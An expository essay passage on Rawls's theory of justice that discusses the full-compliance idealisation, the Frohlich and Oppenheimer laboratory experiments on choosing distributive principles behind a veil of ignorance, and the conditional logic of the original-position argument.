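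Physicists know roughly how wrong the ideal gas law is. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, it gives the pressure to within about half a percent. If we squeeze the same gas into one litre, the law predicts 24.6 atmospheres, while an equation that allows for the size and attraction of the molecules gives about 22. So we know when the simple law is accurate enough, whether its answer is too high or too low, and how to correct it. Nobody has a comparable correction for Rawls's assumption of full compliance. If one citizen in ten evades taxes, we don't know how much the best rules for that society differ from the best rules for a society where everybody pays.

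How much the simplification leaves out also depends on the theory. The amount of wrongdoing in a society depends on what its principles forbid, whereas the size of the molecules in a container doesn't depend on which law a physicist uses. Rosenberg notes that more behaviour counts as noncompliance under a stricter theory of justice. A society in which hardly anybody breaks Rawls's rules about fair pay might be full of wrongdoers by Cohen's standards.

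Rosenberg also doubts that the parties could foresee as much as they are supposed to. To choose principles that people will remain willing to follow, they would need to find arrangements that never reward people for exploiting the rules, however society and technology change. He pictures a society moving across a stretchy surface on which higher ground is more just. As the society climbs, it changes the shape of the surface, so a map of the peaks soon becomes out of date. For instance, a country might tax inheritances to spread wealth, then find that rich families have moved their money into trusts that hardly existed before.

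Rawls's defenders can correctly answer that the gas law describes how gases behave, while principles of justice are about how people should behave, so breaking a principle doesn't refute it. But some steps in Rawls's argument are predictions, for instance about loyalty and envy, and these can be wrong by a little or a lot, as the gas law can. A model of a perfectly compliant society may help us see what we are aiming at, but we can't use it to estimate those errors.

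### Asking real people to choose

Because Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose in ignorance, some researchers have put actual people in a similar position. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) reported that groups could reach a consensus, but preferred maximising average income with a guaranteed minimum over the difference principle.

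Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, extended the work to 98 experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. They thought philosophers had made little progress on justice because each reasons alone. In their experiments, five students at a time read about four principles, took a test of their understanding, and practised by individually choosing principles for small sums of money. The group then spent about 25 minutes on average discussing which principle to adopt, and voted by secret ballot. In most versions, the researchers then randomly assigned each student to an income class. If the group had agreed on a principle, they paid everyone according to a distribution that satisfied it. Otherwise they picked a distribution at random.

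One of the problems the students studied had five income classes and four possible distributions. The table shows which distribution each principle selects if the classes are the same size, and how many of the 81 groups that made a choice later adopted that principle.

| Principle | Lowest income | Highest income | Average | Groups that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the lowest income | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 | 1 |
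| Maximise the average | $12,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 | 10 |
| Maximise the average, with a floor (here $14,000) | $14,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 | 63 |
| Maximise the average, with a limit on the gap between top and bottom (here $15,000) | $13,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 | 7 |

78% of the groups chose a floor, and only one group chose the principle that represented Rawls's. Groups agreed surprisingly easily, with 76 of the 83 that had to be unanimous reaching a decision. All seven failures were in Poland, where the researchers had mistakenly ended the experiment at the first deadlock.

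In the table, raising the lowest income from $14,000 to $15,000 lowers the average by $3,000, which may explain why the floor was so popular. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought Rawls's case for maximin was really a case for insurance. People insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, but they don't give up everything else to make the worst outcome as good as possible.

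The floor principle resembles restricted utility but leaves out the part about liberties and opportunity. Darwinian Conservatism (2014) points out that in the 1990s Rawls counted a view of this kind among the reasonable forms of liberalism, though he still preferred the difference principle.

### Do these choices refute Rawls?

Rawls can say that the students' situation lacked the features he thought made maximin sensible. Most of them knew that chance would assign them to a class, which is close to Harsanyi's set-up, and at worst they would go home with very little money. They also knew their own temperament and politics, and the basic liberties were never at stake.

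Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested some of these points. They lowered the worst outcomes and raised the best. They gave some students a $40 credit and told them that they were dividing up losses, because people usually mind losing money more than failing to gain it. In another version they removed every mention of justice. In 18 of the groups that made a choice, the students expected to earn their incomes by working on an unknown task, so they couldn't calculate their chances. Since only one group in the whole project chose to maximise the lowest income, none of these changes can have made students much more likely to choose the difference principle. The experiments are still very different from a choice about a whole life, but they make it harder to believe that people who reason impartially about income will naturally choose maximin.

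The consensus was also weaker than it looks, because the groups chose floors ranging from $2,000 to $24,000. The North American averages were between about $10,300 and $11,300, and the Polish average was about $19,700. A floor of $2,000 excludes none of the distributions in the table, so choosing it amounts to maximising the average. As one student remarked, a very high floor is much like maximising the lowest income.

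The students' backgrounds did not predict which principle their group chose. But their attitudes to redistribution explained 44% of the variation in the level of the floor, and attitudes and location together explained 57%. Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat the choice of principle as the result of impartial reasoning and the level of the floor as the result of bargaining. That distinction is convenient for their conclusion, since political arguments about the welfare state are often about the level.

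Many groups worried that a high floor would make people lazy, although in most of the experiments nobody had any work to do and chance alone determined the incomes. The students were evidently thinking about real societies and using their own beliefs about incentives. Students who believed that people hardly respond to taxes might have chosen a higher floor, or even the difference principle. So the experiments don't settle whose social science the parties should believe, because the students relied on their own.

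Real people also care about one another, unlike Rawls's parties. According to an abstract reprinted in National Affairs' *alls fair*, Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch compared people's choices behind a veil with their choices when they knew their position. They chose more equal distributions behind the veil, though only a minority followed maximin. Many wanted more equality for its own sake as well as for insurance. When someone gives up money to make the result more equal, we can learn little from that choice about how cautious a purely self-interested party would be.

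Different versions of the veil can lead people to different choices. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) found that asking people to imagine an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision made them more willing to favour the greater good, for instance by sacrificing one person to save several. In experiments by Weidinger and co-authors (2023), people who did not know their own position in a group were more likely to want an AI assistant to put the worst-off member first. Telling people that they have an equal chance of being anyone gives them Harsanyi's premise, so it is unsurprising that they often reach something like his conclusion.

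### Living under the rule

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also wanted to know whether people would still support a principle after they had lost money because of it. In 28 of the experiments, students corrected spelling mistakes in difficult passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Pay rose steeply with the number of errors a student found, from $1 for four to $13 for ten. After each of three rounds, the researchers taxed those above the floor to bring everybody else up to it. Eighteen groups had chosen their own principle, and the researchers imposed a floor on the other ten.

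Support for the floor principle hardly changed. Of 105 students, 68 ranked it first before they started work and 66 did so at the end. Neither the students who paid the tax nor those who received the money turned significantly against it. Of the 101 students who reported their satisfaction throughout, 21 ended more satisfied than they began, 18 ended less satisfied, and the rest ended equally satisfied.

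These results bear on the strains of commitment, about which Rawls and Lomasky had little evidence. Some participants learned that they were among the better off, paid to support the others, and still thought the rule was fair. But the rule set a floor rather than applying the difference principle, and a student who loses a few dollars to four people in the same room during a single session is in a very different position from a surgeon who pays half her income to strangers for thirty years.

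Output generally rose from round to round. In groups that had chosen their own principle, the least productive students improved a lot, so the others had to transfer less to them. The least productive students made no such gain in groups where the researchers had imposed the floor. Students who had helped choose a principle were also more confident in their rankings and, at least at first, more satisfied with the rule.

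If choosing the rule caused these differences, Dworkin's distinction between real and hypothetical agreements matters in practice as well as in theory. Showing citizens that they would have chosen Rawls's principles might motivate them less than having voted for those principles. But Frohlich and Oppenheimer's main analysis compared ten groups that had a floor imposed on them with eleven that had chosen one. This comparison is not quite fair, because groups that disliked the idea of a floor could choose another rule and so drop out of the comparison, while groups that had a floor imposed on them could not. The researchers could have separated the effect of choosing the rule from the effect of liking it by letting every group vote, then giving some groups, picked by lot, the rule they chose without telling them that their vote had decided it.

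Experiments like these can show what people choose when a researcher tells them the options and pay-offs, and whether they stick to their choice for an hour or two, but not whether an actual tax system would produce those pay-offs. In the table above, the distribution with the highest floor has an average of $18,200 because the researchers chose that figure. Had they chosen $21,000, groups would have given up very little average income to get the highest floor, and more of them might have chosen it. In a real economy, the average depends on how millions of people respond to taxes, how well the government spends the money, and who has the power to change the rules.

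### What follows if the premises are true

If we write Rawls's reasoning out in the way Norton recommends, it has roughly this form:

- **Moral constraints:** Principles of justice must be ones that people would choose as free and equal citizens, without using facts about themselves to gain an advantage.
- **Facts:** People respond to incentives, utilitarian institutions might oppress some of them, the two principles would secure a decent minimum, and so on.
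- **Choice:** People who accepted those constraints and believed those facts would choose the two principles over the alternatives on the list.
- **Conclusion:** The two principles are the most reasonable ones on the list.

Dworkin's and Caplan's objections are mainly about the moral constraints, and Cohen would say that justice lies entirely in those constraints. The laboratory studies bear on the choice Rawls attributes to the parties, and they give some reason to doubt that choice for income. Imagining the original position more vividly does not confirm its factual assumptions about how societies work.

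The original position can establish that certain principles follow if we accept certain moral constraints and certain facts about how societies work. Galileo's result is also conditional: bodies fall at the same rate if there is no air. That is worth knowing, but predicting how a cannon ball and a musket ball will fall from a tower also requires knowing about the air. Similarly, a reader can accept Rawls's constraints and every step of his reasoning, and still reject the difference principle because she thinks he is wrong about how people behave.
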